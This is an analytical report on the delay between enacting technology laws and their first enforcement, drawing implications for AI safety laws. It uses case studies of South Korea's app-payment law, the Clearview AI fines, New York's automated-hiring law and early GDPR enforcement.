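# The delay between passing a technology law and first enforcing it, and what it implies for AI safety laws

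## The steps between passing a law and punishing a breach

Years often pass between the adoption of a technology law and the first punishment under it. This enforcement lag runs from enactment to the first sanction. Enactment is the date a legislature gives a law final approval or a head of state signs it. The first sanction is the first final decision in which a regulator or court imposes a penalty or binding order for a breach. The lag measures how long the threat of sanctions remains untested. It does not measure whether the law works, because firms often begin to comply long before anyone pays a fine. The lag matters for AI because governments have begun to pass laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, and those systems can change considerably in the time a regulator needs to finish one case.

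### From adoption to payment

In an invented example, a parliament adopts a Connected Toys Act in month 0, requiring makers of internet-connected toys to protect the recordings their toys make of children. The Act enters into force three weeks later. It is now law, but toymakers don't have to do anything yet. (In the United States, by contrast, a federal statute generally takes effect on the day of its enactment, as the blogger crankylibrarian explains in *Policy Surveillance 101*.) The toymakers' duties begin in month 24, the Act's application date. The two years before that are a grace period, which parliament included so that firms could prepare. Some laws also set a later enforcement-power date, before which the regulator may not lawfully investigate or punish. This Act sets both dates in month 24.

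The Act requires "appropriate" security and leaves the ministry to define the term. Officials must then draft, consult on and publish secondary rules, ideally before month 24. If they run late, toymakers have a legal duty but no definition of what it requires. New York adopted restrictions on children's social media in 2024 but still had not finished the regulations late in 2025, and LegalReader considered the law mostly a political gesture for the moment. *Enforcement in an age of accelerated innovation*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, lists the habit of leaving hard questions to secondary legislation among the causes of delay in EU technology law, along with understaffing and slow courts.

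Parliament could have skipped the secondary rules and enacted a bare standard of reasonable care, but that would mostly have shifted the work to the investigator. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the legal economist Louis Kaplow's point that broad standards take less work to write than precise rules but more to apply, because someone has to settle their meaning later.

The Act also creates a Toy Data Authority. Before the Authority can punish anyone, the government has to appoint its head, fund it and hire investigators, and the Authority has to adopt procedural rules for deciding cases. Suppose this takes until month 30, half a year after the duties began to apply.

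In month 31, a parents' group complains that a talking toy bear has been sending bedtime conversations to an open server. The Authority responds with an information request, a formal demand for documents that doesn't yet find any breach. It opens a full investigation in month 36. In month 48, it sends the bear's maker its provisional findings (called a statement of objections in EU competition law), and the maker can see the file and reply. A regulator that rushes this stage risks losing in court. In month 58, the Authority decides that the maker broke the law, fines it and orders it to close the server.

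That decision is the first sanction. It is final in that it closes the regulator's case, though the maker can still appeal. The enforcement lag is 58 months, but the decision came 34 months after the duties applied and 27 months after the complaint. Other start and end dates are defensible, and the choice can change the measured lag by years.

Real investigations can be as slow as the invented one. According to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of misinformation law, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It reached its first non-compliance decision in December 2025, with significant parts of the case still open. A decision also doesn't have to include a fine. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) examined 205 decisions on requests to erase personal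 data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and found that about 55% were warnings or criticism without a financial penalty. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) describes a similar range of penalties in China's personal information law. The mildest are warnings and orders to correct violations, followed by fines and the removal of apps. The most severe are fines of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover, suspension of the business and bans on individual executives.

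The bear's maker appeals in month 60. A court may uphold the fine, reduce it, annul it or send the case back. During the appeal, the order to close the server may still apply unless a judge suspends it, but in many systems the maker can provide a bank guarantee instead of paying the fine. The first court rules in month 84 and a higher court in month 100. The maker pays in month 102, eight and a half years after parliament voted.

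### Who may punish, and how

A new agency probably takes the longest to start enforcing a law. Parliament could have given the toy law to an existing consumer protection office. An existing regulator has staff and a working procedure from the first day, but it also has a full caseload and may have nobody who can analyze a toy's software. Sometimes many bodies share enforcement. About 28 national authorities enforce the GDPR, and a European board can give them binding rulings on disputed points.

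Public prosecutors don't need to be set up either, but they have other crimes to pursue. The US Congress passed its main law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in 1986, but *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from 2013, describes prosecutions as sporadic and light even after that. Private claimants are a fourth possibility. If the Act lets parents sue for damages, they can go to court as soon as the duties apply, whether or not the Authority has hired anyone.

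Private suits can also apply a law to disputes far from its purpose. Congress later allowed such suits under the hacking statute, and Dickinson describes how companies used it as a weapon in business and workplace disputes. A first sanction may therefore provide little information about the firms that legislators had in mind. The same can be true when public enforcers impose it, because they cannot pursue every breach and, as Dickinson points out, have career reasons to prefer cases that make headlines. This report therefore also uses a stricter marker, the meaningful sanction, which falls on a firm that the law was chiefly aimed at and is large or intrusive enough to change what that firm does.

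The kind of penalty also affects the delay. For an administrative fine, the regulator investigates, finds a breach and sets the amount itself, and the firm must go to court to overturn it. For a court penalty, the regulator or prosecutor must prove the case to a judge before the firm owes anything. If the penalty is criminal, the standard of proof is higher and individuals may face prison. Other things being equal, the first sanction should come sooner under an administrative system but take longer to defend, because the court reviews it afterwards. One law can use both routes. Under the GDPR, regulators in most EU countries fine firms directly, but Denmark's legal system does not allow this, so its courts impose the fines as criminal penalties.

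### The pacing problem and its critics

People who complain that the law lags behind technology usually mean the pacing problem, a separate delay between the arrival of a technology and the arrival of a law about it. For the toy law, that delay ran from the first bear with a microphone to month 0, and ended before the enforcement lag began. Either delay can be short when the other is long. A legislature can act within a year but leave the new regulator without staff, or take twenty years to pass a statute that an existing agency then enforces in months.

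The pacing problem and the enforcement lag share a cause. Dickinson draws on the legal scholar Thomas McGarity's account of ossification, the accumulation of mandatory analyses, internal reviews and expected lawsuits that makes American agencies slow to issue rules or unwilling to try. Ossification lengthens the pacing problem when an agency is writing the first rules for a technology, and the enforcement lag when an existing statute cannot operate without secondary rules.

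Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the metaphor of a race between law and technology because it treats them as two things at measurable stages of progress. She replaces it with four more specific problems: a new technology may need a special law to restrict or encourage it, people may be unsure how existing rules apply to it, those rules may cover too much or too little of the new conduct, or they may rest on a premise that no longer holds. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, cause none of these problems and require no change in the law.

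Others go further and doubt that new technology often calls for new law at all. Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, compared internet law to an imaginary course on horses. Courts hear cases about horse sales and horse kicks, but a student learns more from studying contract and tort than from collecting those cases. Easterbrook, a federal judge, added that whatever he knew about computer networks would be out of date within five years, so tailoring the law to them was futile. He advised lawmakers to get the general law of intellectual property right and then apply it to networks. Dickinson makes a similar case thirty years on, using AI as the example: fraud is still fraud whatever the tool, and statutes written for one technology tend to become outdated. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, argues that law can keep up with technology and is often well ahead of it.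 Lawrence Lessig's reply to Easterbrook, *The Law of the Horse* (1999), accepted that the worry was fair but argued that studying cyberspace offered general lessons, chiefly that software code regulates behaviour alongside law.

The generalists have a good point about the timing of enforcement, because a regulator that applies an old law doesn't have to wait out a grace period or build an agency. Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to act against ChatGPT about 120 days after the chatbot launched. But old laws can also be slow to enforce, because courts have to work out how they apply. Easterbrook's own example of this delay weakens his argument. In 1996 he complained that nobody could say when a researcher might lawfully photocopy an article, a question that had already divided the Supreme Court four to four in 1975. Specific statutes can also take courts a long time to interpret.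 The Supreme Court first interpreted the hacking statute in 2021, 35 years after enactment, when it held by six votes to three that a police officer who searched a database for private reasons had not broken it.

### Base rates and reference classes

The new head of the Toy Data Authority would probably predict the date of the first fine from the plan: six months to hire, a year to investigate, and a few months to decide. Forecasters are wary of predictions made this way. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years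 later.

The expert supplied a base rate, a record of how often or how soon something happened in comparable past cases, known as the reference class. Flyvbjerg's method is to choose a class of past cases, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new case within it. For laws, the outcome is the lag in months from enactment to first sanction. Laws that nobody has yet enforced are the equivalent of the 40% who gave up. Statisticians call these cases right-censored, because their lag is known only to exceed the law's present age. A forecaster who drops them from the class will underestimate the typical lag, and survival analysis is the standard way to include them.

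A forecasting experiment gives better evidence that the habit helps than one story about a curriculum does. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave volunteers in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments less than an hour of training, which included the use of comparison classes. The training improved their Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened, by 6 to 11% over the control condition. It also covered other techniques, so the improvement cannot all be credited to base rates.

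The weak point is the choice of reference class. Hajek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. The toy law can be classed as a privacy law, a product safety law or a law with a new regulator, and each class may have a different typical lag. Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for its members to be truly comparable, and he concedes that this is harder for unfamiliar technologies. He could also draw on several hundred forecasts for roads and railways, while there are far fewer major technology laws.

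### What researchers have measured

Most existing measurements are of how fast governments make law. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) compares two paths from principles to European legislation. For data protection, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued principles in 1980 and the EU adopted a directive in 1995. For AI, the OECD issued principles in 2019 and the EU proposed a law in 2021. Allowing for uncertainty about where each debate began, AI was moving about twice as fast by the paper's estimate. The AI timeline ends at a proposal, though, so it leaves out the time needed to adopt the law and issue a first fine.

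*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures the time from six AI milestones to binding rules in China, the EU, the UK and the US. It reports a median of 32 to 62 months for the EU. For China it reports 10.2 months in one passage and 31 in another, so its figures are rough at best. They don't include any delay between a rule becoming binding and its first enforcement.

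Two other attempts use the word "enforcement", or something close to it, without observing any enforcement. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) models the EU's AI Act as taking 1.67 years from ChatGPT's launch to entry into force, followed by two years of rollout. The two years come from the Act's own timetable. In the paper's simulation, legislating a year earlier cuts the accumulated gap between adoption of the technology and regulation by 64.2%, while halving the rollout cuts it by only 30.3%. Much of that difference is arithmetic, because legislating a year earlier moves the midpoint of the rollout by a full year and halving the rollout moves it by half a year.

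Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* measures the time from the first public report of an AI failure to the day a regulator can act on it, whether or not the regulator has punished anyone. The median is 2,032 days, or about five and a half years, but it is based on 9 of the project's 90 events, because the other 81 had not reached that stage.

Studies that look at sanctions tend to stay within one field. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) lists the first publicly recorded GDPR action in each country. These actions date from September 2018 to September 2019, roughly four to sixteen months after the law began to apply, and several countries had none in that period. The study notes that a country's first action may not be its first economically significant fine. The delays also look short partly because they exclude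 the two-year grace period before the law applied. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compares more countries, but it ranks how actively they enforce their privacy laws instead of measuring how long enforcement took to begin. It places Singapore and South Africa among the low enforcers, although their laws are more than a decade old, and finds that enforcement of India's 2023 act had not yet begun.

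A search for this report found no published study that estimates the time from enactment to first sanction across several fields of law, though a longer search of the law journals might find one. Without one, anyone who wants a base rate has to calculate it from the dates of individual statutes and decisions.

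## Choosing the dates that start and stop the clock

Three dates can reasonably start the clock on an enforcement lag and five events can stop it, so a single law can have up to fifteen different lags.

### Three starts and five ends

The date of enactment is the easiest start date to find. If a bill goes to a president or mayor for signature, this is the date it is signed or becomes law unsigned. Each law has only one enactment date, and a regulator cannot change it.

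The application date is a fairer start for judging how fast a regulator worked, because nobody could breach the duty earlier. It is also messier, because one statute can set several application dates. The enforcement-power date matters only where a legislature sets it later than the application date. A regulator that already has the power sometimes promises not to use it for some months, but this does not change the enforcement-power date.

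The five possible ends are:

- The first information request under the law. Many requests are confidential, so the earliest public one may not be the earliest.
- The first formal proceeding, meaning the first case against a named firm under a procedure that can end in a sanction.
- The first sanction. Warnings, provisional findings and proposed fines don't count, because none of them imposes a penalty or a binding order.
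- The first meaningful sanction, which has to pass the test set out below.
- The first sanction upheld on appeal, meaning the first that a court confirms at least in part, with no further appeal possible.

If several authorities enforce one law, the earliest decision by any of them stops the clock for the whole law.

### Where the months go

The lag is the sum of three stretches of time:

L = G + O + D

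G is the grace period, from enactment until the duty applies and the regulator may enforce it. O is the time from then until the regulator opens the case that leads to the first sanction. D is the time it takes to decide that case. For the toy law, G was 24 months, O was 12 and D was 22, for a total of 58 months. An optional last term, A, covers the appeal. The toymaker's appeal took 42 months, which raises the total to 100.

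O can make a regulator look idle when it was not. An authority may open a difficult case against a large company, then open a simple case against a small one and issue its first fine there. O and D both come from the simple case, so they leave out the authority's earlier work on the difficult one.

The regulator is set up while the other periods run, so its setup time is not added to the sum. Let B be the time from enactment until the regulator is staffed. Hiring can delay a case only if B is longer than G, and then by no more than the excess. The Toy Data Authority was ready in month 30, six months after the grace period ended, so hiring can explain at most half of the 12 months in O. The excess can also extend into D. An authority that has investigators but no procedural rules can collect documents, but it cannot lawfully decide anything.

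### When a regulator counts as staffed

A regulator counts as staffed from the date on which the last of four conditions becomes true:

- its head is in office, or enough commissioners are in office to vote;
- its budget covers the duty in question;
- it has assigned investigators to that duty who can examine the product, alone or with outside experts;
- it has rules in force for taking a case from complaint to decision.

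Appointment notices, budgets, published procedures and testimony to legislators usually show when a regulator was staffed. A regulator counts as staffed once it can decide one case, even if policing the whole industry would take ten times the staff. An existing regulator given a new duty must meet this test for that duty, however well it performs its old ones. A regulator can also stop being staffed, for instance when a commission loses its quorum.

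### When a sanction counts as meaningful

Four questions decide whether a sanction is meaningful:

- Target: is this the kind of firm that legislators chiefly had in mind, judging by the statute's text, its thresholds and the debates?
- Finality: has the authority taken its final decision?
- Size: is the fine at least 1% of the firm's annual turnover in the jurisdiction, or of its worldwide turnover if it has none there?
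- Conduct: does the decision order the firm to change a product, contract or business practice by a deadline?

To count, a sanction must meet the tests for target and finality, and the test for either size or conduct. An order can count without a large fine because it applies directly to the practice, whereas a rich firm can pay a fine and carry on as before. The 1% threshold is a convention. It is well below legal maximums such as the 5% of turnover in China's personal information law, and a stricter threshold would exclude some fines that count here.

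### South Korea's in-app payment law

In 2021 South Korea amended its Telecommunications Business Act to stop app stores from forcing developers to use a particular payment system. Korean media called the amendment the "Google Gapjil Prevention Act" (*gapjil* means bullying by the stronger party). *South Korea Fines Apple Over App Store* (Tsai, 2026) links to Tsai's own coverage of the bill from 1 September 2021, and that date serves here as an approximate enactment date.

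Kang's *KCC Re-requests Google and Apple to Submit Compliance Plan* reports that by 25 October 2021 the communications commission had rejected the companies' compliance plans and demanded new ones. Cha reports that the detailed rules, set out in an enforcement decree, took effect on 15 March 2022, along with criteria for deciding when a store had coerced a developer. That date serves here as the application date, although the demands of October 2021 suggest that the ban itself may have applied sooner. If so, some months move from G to O, but the total stays the same.

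Two events could count as the first formal proceeding. Cha's *The Korea Communications Commission Begins Inspection on 'Forced Payment Methods'* reports that the commission began on-site inspections of Google, Apple and a Korean store on 17 May 2022, after a publishers' association complained. On 16 August it moved to a "fact-finding investigation". Only the August step counts, because Asia Economy's *KCC Targeting Google Shifts to Fact-Finding... IT Industry Criticism and Support Simultaneously* describes it as the one that could lead to fines or corrective orders.

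Anyone who compiles lags from headlines could mistake the next date, October 2023, for the date the fines were imposed. That month the commission announced that Google might have to pay as much as 47.5 billion won and Apple as much as 20.5 billion. Asia Economy's headline, *KCC Imposes 68 Billion KRW Fine on Google and Apple*, presents the fines as imposed, but the article explains that the commission still had to hear the companies and vote. The vote took three more years. Jie attributes the delay to prolonged paralysis at the commission and then a government reorganization, so for a time the commission could not decide a case it had been able to investigate. In May 2026 a civic group was still complaining that no penalties had been imposed, according to MLex's *South Korean civic group urges action against Apple, Google over in-app payments* (2026).

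The final decision came on 28 October 2026. *Korea fines Google, Apple combined $47.6 mil. over in-app payment practices* (Nam, 2026) reports fines of 42.9 billion won for Google and 20.81 billion won for Apple, and says the 2023 notice had no legal effect. The lag is therefore about 62 months, whereas stopping the clock at the 2023 notice would have given 25. The grace period lasted about six and a half months, opening the case took five, and deciding it took just over 50.

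The decision's significance depends more on the order than on the fines. In 2023, KED Global's *Apple, Google may face $50.4 mn fine over in-app billing in Korea* reported that critics called the proposed fines a slap on the wrist for companies that dominate the app market. Google's final fine reaches 1% of its annual turnover in Korea only if that turnover is no more than about 4.3 trillion won. For Apple, the equivalent limit is about 2.1 trillion won.

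The decision counts as enforcement whatever the companies' turnover, because it orders them to change their conduct. Google and Apple must both allow links to outside payment sites and revise their commissions within three months. Google had announced in March 2026 that it would allow external payments and cut its fees from 31 December, so any change may not be due entirely to the order. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google and Apple fined in South Korea over in-app payment rules*, reports that Apple disagrees with the decision. An appeal could still overturn it, so if the clock stops only when a sanction is upheld on appeal, it is still running.

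### The fines on Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells access to its database to clients including police forces. On 27 May 2021, activists complained about the company to authorities in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the UK (Fortune, 2021). The EU had adopted the GDPR, which had applied since 25 May 2018, on 27 April 2016.

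Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* gives the dates of the decisions that followed. France ordered the company to stop processing the data and delete it on 16 December 2021. Italy fined it €20 million on 10 February 2022, and Greece fined it the same amount that July. France fined it €20 million in October 2022 because it had ignored the order, and another €5.2 million in May 2023. In September 2024, according to Fortune (2024), the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million and banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands. These fines total €95.7 million.

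The lag from the GDPR's enactment is 68 months to the French order against Clearview, 69 to the Italian fine and 100 to the Dutch fine. None of these is the GDPR's enforcement lag, because regulators had sanctioned other firms under it years before. They are also poor measures of how fast the authorities worked, since Clearview only came to wide public attention in 2020 and France issued its order less than seven months after the activists complained. Because the enforcement lag is a measure of the law, the delay for a firm that arrives or comes to light after the law applies needs to be counted separately, starting with the complaint or the conduct.

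The Clearview case also shows a gap in the test for a meaningful sanction. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, but a company whose product is a database of other people's faces is close enough to the law's central concern to meet the test's requirement on target. The Italian decision was final, and it ordered the company to delete Italians' data. The fine also meets the requirement on size. Privacy International describes €20 million as the maximum, and the GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the fine must have been at least 4% of Clearview's turnover. In Greece, the fine was more than double the authority's previous record, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

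Little of this seems to have affected Clearview. Solomon (2025) reports that the company had paid none of its fines and apparently had not deleted the European data. Three years after the Italian decision, Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* describes an Italian official seeking help from the US Federal Trade Commission just to notify the company formally. Clearview claims that it does not operate in the EU, which leaves the authorities with little to seize. CPO Magazine argues that unpaid fines still help because they make it harder for Clearview to enter the European market and deter similar firms. That is plausible, but these benefits are different from changing what Clearview does.

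The test should therefore count a sanction as meaningful only if the authority has a practical way to collect the fine or compel the change, or if the firm complies anyway. Under this test, the Clearview decisions are still sanctions, but none is meaningful. Authorities should find it easier to enforce sanctions against a company with offices, bank accounts and paying customers in their jurisdiction.

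### New York City's law on automated hiring

Local Law 144 bars employers from using software to score or rank job candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

According to the certificate in *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), the council passed the bill on 10 November 2021 and the mayor returned it unsigned on 13 December. The December date is the better start for the clock, because the mayor could still have acted on the bill in November. The duties and penalties took effect on 1 January 2023, but the regulator was still writing the rules. It had published a second draft only nine days earlier and held another hearing on 23 January. In February, *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) gave 15 April as the date from which companies would need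 audits. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection) later set 5 July 2023 for the start of enforcement. The statute contains no such delay, so the application date and the enforcement-power date both remain 1 January. Counting from July would leave out six months of delay that the department chose.

The department was an inherited regulator and was not staffed for this duty. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department had received no new resources for the law and was not expert in AI or discrimination. She also said that it had received few complaints. The department met some of the conditions, because it had a commissioner and a complaints procedure, but it lacked the budget and probably the investigators.

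State auditors soon gave a reason to doubt that last point. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that they examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". Three quarters of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited its limited resources. It accepted most of the recommendations but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare.

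Timko and Schmidt call enforcement actions rare, which implies there were some, but neither they nor DLA Piper mentions a fine. If the department has still imposed no penalty or binding order, the lag exceeded 59 months by early December 2026. The first may come soon. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more money, more staff and a research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities.

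A first fine might not be meaningful when it comes. The law allows up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year would owe at most $546,500, which is less than 1% of turnover for any company that takes in more than about $55 million in the city. Failing to notify applicants could cost far more, because each missing notice is a separate violation, and 10,000 uninformed applicants could in principle mean about $15 million in fines. The city can also ask a court to order compliance, and that order would rule on the employer's conduct.

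Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using hiring tools altogether, although nobody was enforcing the law. A law can affect cautious firms long before it is first enforced, and the lag is a better indication of the threat facing the others.

### The two measures used from here on

The table gives the lag in months for each event. The figures for South Korea are approximate because its enactment date is.

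| Event that stops the clock | From enactment | From application date |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea: demand for new compliance plans, October 2021 | 2 | before it |
| South Korea: formal investigation, August 2022 | 12 | 5 |
| South Korea: proposed fines, October 2023 | 25 | 19 |
| South Korea: final fines and orders, October 2026 | 62 | 55 |
| Clearview: French order, December 2021 | 68 | 43 |
| Clearview: Italian fine, February 2022 | 69 | 45 |
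| Clearview: Dutch fine and ban, September 2024 | 100 | 75 |
| New York: no fine known by 5 December 2026 | over 59 | over 47 |

From here on, the clock starts at enactment. Someone who reads that a parliament has passed an AI law wants to know how long it will be before anyone enforces it, and the grace period is part of that wait. The enactment date is also less open to dispute than the later dates, which slipped twice in New York and, in South Korea, depend on how one reads the decree. But a long grace period can make an efficient regulator look slow, so any long grace period needs its own figure.

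One measure stops the clock at the first sanction, and the other stops it at the first meaningful sanction. Information requests and formal proceedings are too early to serve as the end date. South Korea's commission demanded documents within two months, but it was another five years before a binding order required either company to change anything. Waiting for a court to uphold the sanction on appeal would stop the clock too late, or never, since a firm may accept its fine without appealing.

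The first sanction is easier to date and to compare across countries, but it can be a small fine on a minor firm, as happened early in the GDPR's history. The first meaningful sanction is closer to what matters for frontier developers, but identifying it takes some judgment about targets, turnover and reach. In South Korea, one decision was both the first sanction and the first meaningful one. New York has imposed neither, as far as is known, so its law enters any estimate as a right-censored case.

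## Data protection laws

More than a hundred countries have data protection laws, and most of their regulators publish at least some decisions, so this field offers more material for measuring enforcement lags than any other. Seven of the eight regimes examined here have imposed a sanction, and each imposed its first between 26 and 114 months after enactment. The GDPR had the shortest lag, even though critics treat it as the standard example of a strict law that regulators enforce slowly. Their complaint is mostly about the largest technology companies, whose cases went through a separate and slower procedure.

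### The GDPR's first sanctions

The EU adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016. Its duties and the power to punish breaches both took effect on 25 May 2018, 25 months later. Nearly all the national authorities that enforce the law already existed, but the board that settles their disputes, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), was new.

Many of these existing regulators did not yet have the staff for their new duties. In a Reuters survey that Insurance Journal published in May 2018, 17 of 24 authorities said they lacked the necessary funding or would at first lack the legal powers, and only five had both. Many national parliaments had not updated their laws in time. Slovenia's did not do so until December 2022, so its authority could not impose the GDPR's fines for more than four years.

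The survey may make regulators look less ready than they were, since some respondents were pressing their governments for money. It also grouped a lack of funding with a lack of legal powers, which is more serious because a regulator with a small budget can still pursue some cases, while one without legal powers cannot fine anybody. Ireland's regulator, which mattered most for large technology firms because Google, Apple, Twitter and Facebook had their European headquarters there, declined to answer.

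Money was still short two years after the application date, when only nine of 30 authorities were happy with their resources, according to the digital rights group Access Now (Tech Monitor, 2020). *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*, which draws on a survey of 18 authorities and 16 interviews, found that almost half had chosen a strongly deterrent strategy, but that many of them lacked the staff or expertise to carry it out.

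Even so, the first binding orders came within weeks. On 6 July 2018 Britain's Information Commissioner ordered AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that had worked on British political campaigns, to stop processing Britons' data. The company appealed, and in October the Commissioner replaced the order with a narrower one about leftover campaign data. Marit Hansen, the head of the authority in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, told IAPP that by late August it had also banned several webcam operators from streaming recognizable people on beaches and in harbours. She added that a first fine within six months "would be quick".

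Austria issued its first GDPR fine on 12 September 2018, less than four months after the regulation began to apply, to a sports betting café whose cameras covered the street and a car park. *First Austrian Fine* (Austrian DPA, 2018) puts the total at €5,280, while Freshfields' *First GDPR fine issued by Austrian data protection regulator* gives €4,800. Austrian procedure adds 10% to a penalty for costs, which is exactly the difference, so the two figures probably describe the same fine.

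Portugal may have issued a fine even earlier. Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement* dates the fine to 17 July 2018, but Sharma's *GDPR Case Study* dates it to October. A provisional decision in July and a final one in October would explain the conflict. The hospital had 985 registered doctor profiles but 296 doctors. Its defence shows how uncertain an existing regulator's authority under a new law could be. The hospital argued that nobody had formally appointed the authority under the GDPR, according to IAPP's *Portuguese hospital fined 400,000 euros for GDPR violations*. The authority replied that existing Portuguese law already gave it the job.

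These quick results came partly from work the authorities had done before the GDPR applied. The German webcam cases began before 25 May, and Hansen said the legal assessment was the same under the old law, which had lacked only the power to ban. In Austria, 115 fine proceedings were pending 100 days after the application date, and Freshfields notes that 79 of them had begun before the GDPR's duties applied. A regulator that starts with no caseload cannot save time this way.

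The first meaningful sanction came on 21 January 2019, when France's authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million. Its announcement, *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (EDPB, 2019), shows how fast the case moved. The privacy group noyb complained on 25 May 2018, the day the law began to apply, and the French group La Quadrature du Net followed three days later on behalf of 10,000 people. In September, CNIL staff created a Google account on an Android phone and recorded what a new user would see. Without needing internal documents, they found that essential information took up to six clicks to reach and that Google had pre-ticked the box for personalized advertising.

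The size test uses turnover in the jurisdiction, so it doesn't matter that the fine was tiny compared with the worldwide revenue of Google's parent company. €50 million is at least 1% of Google's French turnover if that turnover was no more than €5 billion. It probably was, because the entire French market for online advertising was only about that size in 2018. The first meaningful sanction therefore came 33 months after enactment and eight months after the law began to apply. If the lag is measured from enactment until a court upheld the sanction, it is 50 months, because France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020.

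### Why cases against large companies went to Ireland

The CNIL could decide the Google case alone only because Google had no main establishment in the EU at the time. Normally, when a firm handles data across several member states, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. People can still complain to the authority in their own country, which passes the complaint to the lead authority. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the EDPB issues a binding ruling, and the lead authority then has a month to adopt a final decision that follows it.

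In June 2018, the CNIL asked its counterparts whether Google had a main establishment in the EU. Google had a headquarters in Dublin, but the Irish office then had no power to decide how Android and account creation handled data. Google therefore had no lead authority, and any national authority could act. Google's Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for most European users' data on 22 January 2019, the day after the fine, so national authorities could no longer act on later complaints on that basis.

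Tech Monitor reported that two years after the GDPR's application date, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had over 130 staff and had not fined any private company under the law. It had received 7,215 complaints in the first year. It issued its first decision against a large technology firm on 9 December 2020, fining Twitter €450,000. *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* (Data Protection Commission, 2020) dates each step of the case, which shows how long each one took.

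Twitter had discovered a bug that made some users' protected posts public, and the Commission examined only whether the company had reported it within the 72 hours the GDPR allows and documented it properly. The Commission opened the inquiry on 22 January 2019 and circulated a draft decision 16 months later, on 22 May 2020. Other authorities objected, partly because they found the proposed fine too small. The Commission had suggested between €135,000 and €275,000, according to Hunton's *Irish DPA Issues €450,000 Fine Against Twitter for Data Breach*. The EDPB opened its procedure in September and ruled in November that the Commission must raise the amount. The objections and the EDPB procedure added six and a half months to the 16 that the Commission had taken by itself.

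Twitter's €450,000 fine was far below 1% of its turnover on any measure and concerned paperwork, so the first Irish decision that counts as meaningful is the one against WhatsApp. The inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data began on 10 December 2018, and the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021) records that a draft decision went to the other authorities in December 2020. Silicon Republic's *WhatsApp Ireland fined record €225m for GDPR breaches* (2021) reports that the EDPB again required a higher fine on 28 July 2021. Ireland had proposed €30 million to €50 million. The final decision, dated 20 August 2021, imposed €225 million and ordered WhatsApp to correct its practices. It came 64 months after the GDPR was enacted and 39 months after it began to apply.

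Most of the time in the WhatsApp and Twitter cases passed in Dublin, before the other authorities had seen a draft. The objections and disputes that followed took up only about a quarter of the WhatsApp case and a little more of the Twitter case. Poor cooperation between national authorities, a common explanation for the delays, fits only that later part. *Five Years Under the EU GDPR*, a report for Access Now (Massé, 2023), attributes the delays to differences between national procedures. Authorities disagree, for example, about who counts as a party to a case and who may see the file. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* gives a similar account.

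The lead-authority rule also contributed to that longer stage, though less visibly. It put many of the largest companies under one regulator and set no deadline for its draft decision. If that regulator was slow, the others could do little except invoke an urgency procedure. Under the rule, the other authorities commented formally only after the investigation was over, so their objections came late. In the Twitter case, some authorities wanted Ireland to consider further breaches, but the EDPB could not establish any from the facts Ireland had gathered.

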